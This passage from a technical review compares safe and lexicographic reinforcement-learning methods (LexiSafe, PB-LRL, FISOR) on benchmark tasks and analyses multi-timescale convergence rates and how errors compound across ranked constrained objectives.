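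LexiSafe earned the highest average reward in both groups and kept its average cost within the limit in every task. Its lead over LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and reward, comes mostly from a few tasks such as BallCircle (0.71 against 0.47). LexiSafe also used much more of the permitted cost. If the methods were ranked strictly by cost first, FISOR would rank highest and LexiSafe would rank behind LSPC-O. In SwimmerVel, LexiSafe's average cost was 0.92, and the paper's table doesn't include the spread between agents, so some agents may have exceeded the limit.

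These tests do not include a version of LexiSafe without the safety phase, so they cannot show how much the phase contributes. A driving test in MetaDrive comes closer to showing this. The multi-cost version reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then raised reward while both costs stayed within their limits. When the order of the two costs was reversed, training followed the new order. Ordinary implicit Q-learning on a weighted sum did not produce a satisfactory policy at any of the crash weights tested, from 10 to 5,000. However, the weight on speeding was always 1, so the sweep tried only a narrow set of combinations.

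### Are shrinking step sizes slow?

Yang and colleagues object that PB-LRL's shrinking step sizes complicate the algorithm and slow its convergence. LexiSafe uses constant step sizes instead. Chen and Maguluri's bounds help assess this objection. For a single update that contracts towards one solution, a constant step size removes the initial error exponentially fast but leaves a squared error proportional to the step size. A suitable shrinking step size removes both errors.

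The earlier critic estimates a mean of 0.95. With a constant step of 0.1, it removes 99.9% of the initial error after 66 samples, but the standard deviation of its estimate stays at 0.011. A step of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.0035 but takes about 690 samples to remove the same share of the initial error. Steps of 1/n do better at both points in this example, with a standard deviation of 0.006 after 66 samples and 0.002 after 690, and it continues to fall with more samples.

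The delay in PB-LRL comes more from its chain of rates, each of which must shrink to zero relative to the one before. LexiSafe avoids that chain, but its theorems do not show that training with constant step sizes converges. They give guarantees in terms of the number of recorded samples and assume that training finds the best fit to those samples.

### What each extra timescale costs

*Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Zeng and Doan, 2024) analyses the error of such a chain, in which N variables learn at N different speeds. In this analysis, the squared error after t updates is of the order of the largest term among the step sizes and the squared ratios between neighbouring step sizes. Large steps add noise, and steps of similar size prevent the faster variable from keeping up with the slower one.

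Let the N step sizes be powers of t, from t^(−a) for the fastest to t^(−1) for the slowest. The noise term is t^(−a). If adjacent exponents differ by a/2, the squared ratio of adjacent step sizes is also t^(−a). The N − 1 gaps between exponents add up to 1 − a, so a + (N − 1)a/2 = 1, which gives a = 2/(N + 1).

| Learning rates | Squared error | Updates for a squared error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
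| 1 | t^(−1) | 100 |
| 2 | t^(−2/3) | 1,000 |
| 3 | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| 5 (PB-LRL, two objectives) | t^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |
| 21 (PB-LRL, ten objectives) | t^(−1/11) | 10^22 |

The last column omits constants. PB-LRL would do worse than the table shows, because its conditions require every exponent to exceed 1/2. In the two-objective schedule given earlier, neighbouring exponents differ by 0.1, so the squared ratios are t^(−0.2) and fall to 0.01 after ten billion updates.

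These are upper bounds, so part of the slowdown may come from the method of proof. For two speeds, Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, and Vidyasagar both proved a rate of almost 1/t, instead of the t^(−2/3) in the table. Chandak changed only the algorithm's step sizes, and his proof averages the noise in the slower update. His examples include a Lagrangian method for linear equality constraints, if the objective is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The two-action task does not qualify because its objectives are linear in p. Chen and Maguluri write that it remains unclear whether the known bounds for several timescales are tight, and that a sharp general theory is still missing.

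Zeng and Doan also propose a remedy, an accelerated method that keeps a running average of each sampled direction and moves along that average. All step sizes can then shrink like 1/t, with constant ratios between them, and the squared error falls at nearly 1/t for any N. However, the constants can be very large. If the two numbers that describe the problem's curvature and smoothness both equal 1, the theorem for five variables requires neighbouring step sizes to differ by a factor of about a million. The fastest is then about 10^24 times the slowest, and the bound guarantees no progress before some 10^25 updates. Like Deb and Bhatnagar's theorem, this one requires a unique solution at every level.

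### From one constrained level to many

Constrained MDPs are closer to a single level of the chain. For these, *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* obtains a sample complexity of order ε^(−2.5), the same as for ordinary two-timescale actor-critic. Adding one slowly changing multiplier therefore need not worsen the rate.

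Many guarantees of this kind still apply only to a random mixture of past policies. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how research moved from methods with distinct timescales towards guarantees for the last policy. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare these last-policy guarantees by how many policy gradient evaluations they require. Ding and colleagues' regularised method needs on the order of ε^(−6) evaluations with one constraint. Their optimistic method needs only on the order of log(1/ε), but its constants may be unbounded.

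Lu and colleagues regularise both the policy and the multipliers, and start from a policy that is already nearly optimal for the initial multipliers. With k policy updates per multiplier update, their method needs on the order of ε^(−(2 + 3/2^k)) evaluations for any number of constraints. Ignoring constant factors, an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 10 million evaluations with one policy update, 320,000 with two and 56,000 with three. The extra policy updates partly serve the same purpose as the vanishing ratio of step sizes in PB-LRL. On a constrained choice between two actions, similar to the two-action task, the ordinary method oscillated while theirs settled.

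A designer could apply this method to one level after another. The number of runs would grow only linearly with the number of objectives, but each level would need more accuracy than the next, because errors in the reference values carry over. Suppose every level is solved to within e and no multiplier exceeds λ. An error of e in k_1 can shift the best J_2 by λe, so k_2 may be off by (1 + λ)e. Errors in k_1 and k_2 both shift the best J_3, and by the same reasoning k_i may be off by (1 + λ)^(i−1) e.

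With λ = 10, the factor is 121 for the third objective and about 2.4 billion for the tenth. Keeping the error in the third objective to 0.01 would require e to be about 0.00008. At a rate of ε^(−3.5), each level would then take about 20 million times as many evaluations as for an accuracy of 0.01. With λ = 0.5, the factors are 2.25 and 38, so a long ranking is much easier to learn when the lower objectives gain little from each unit of slack.
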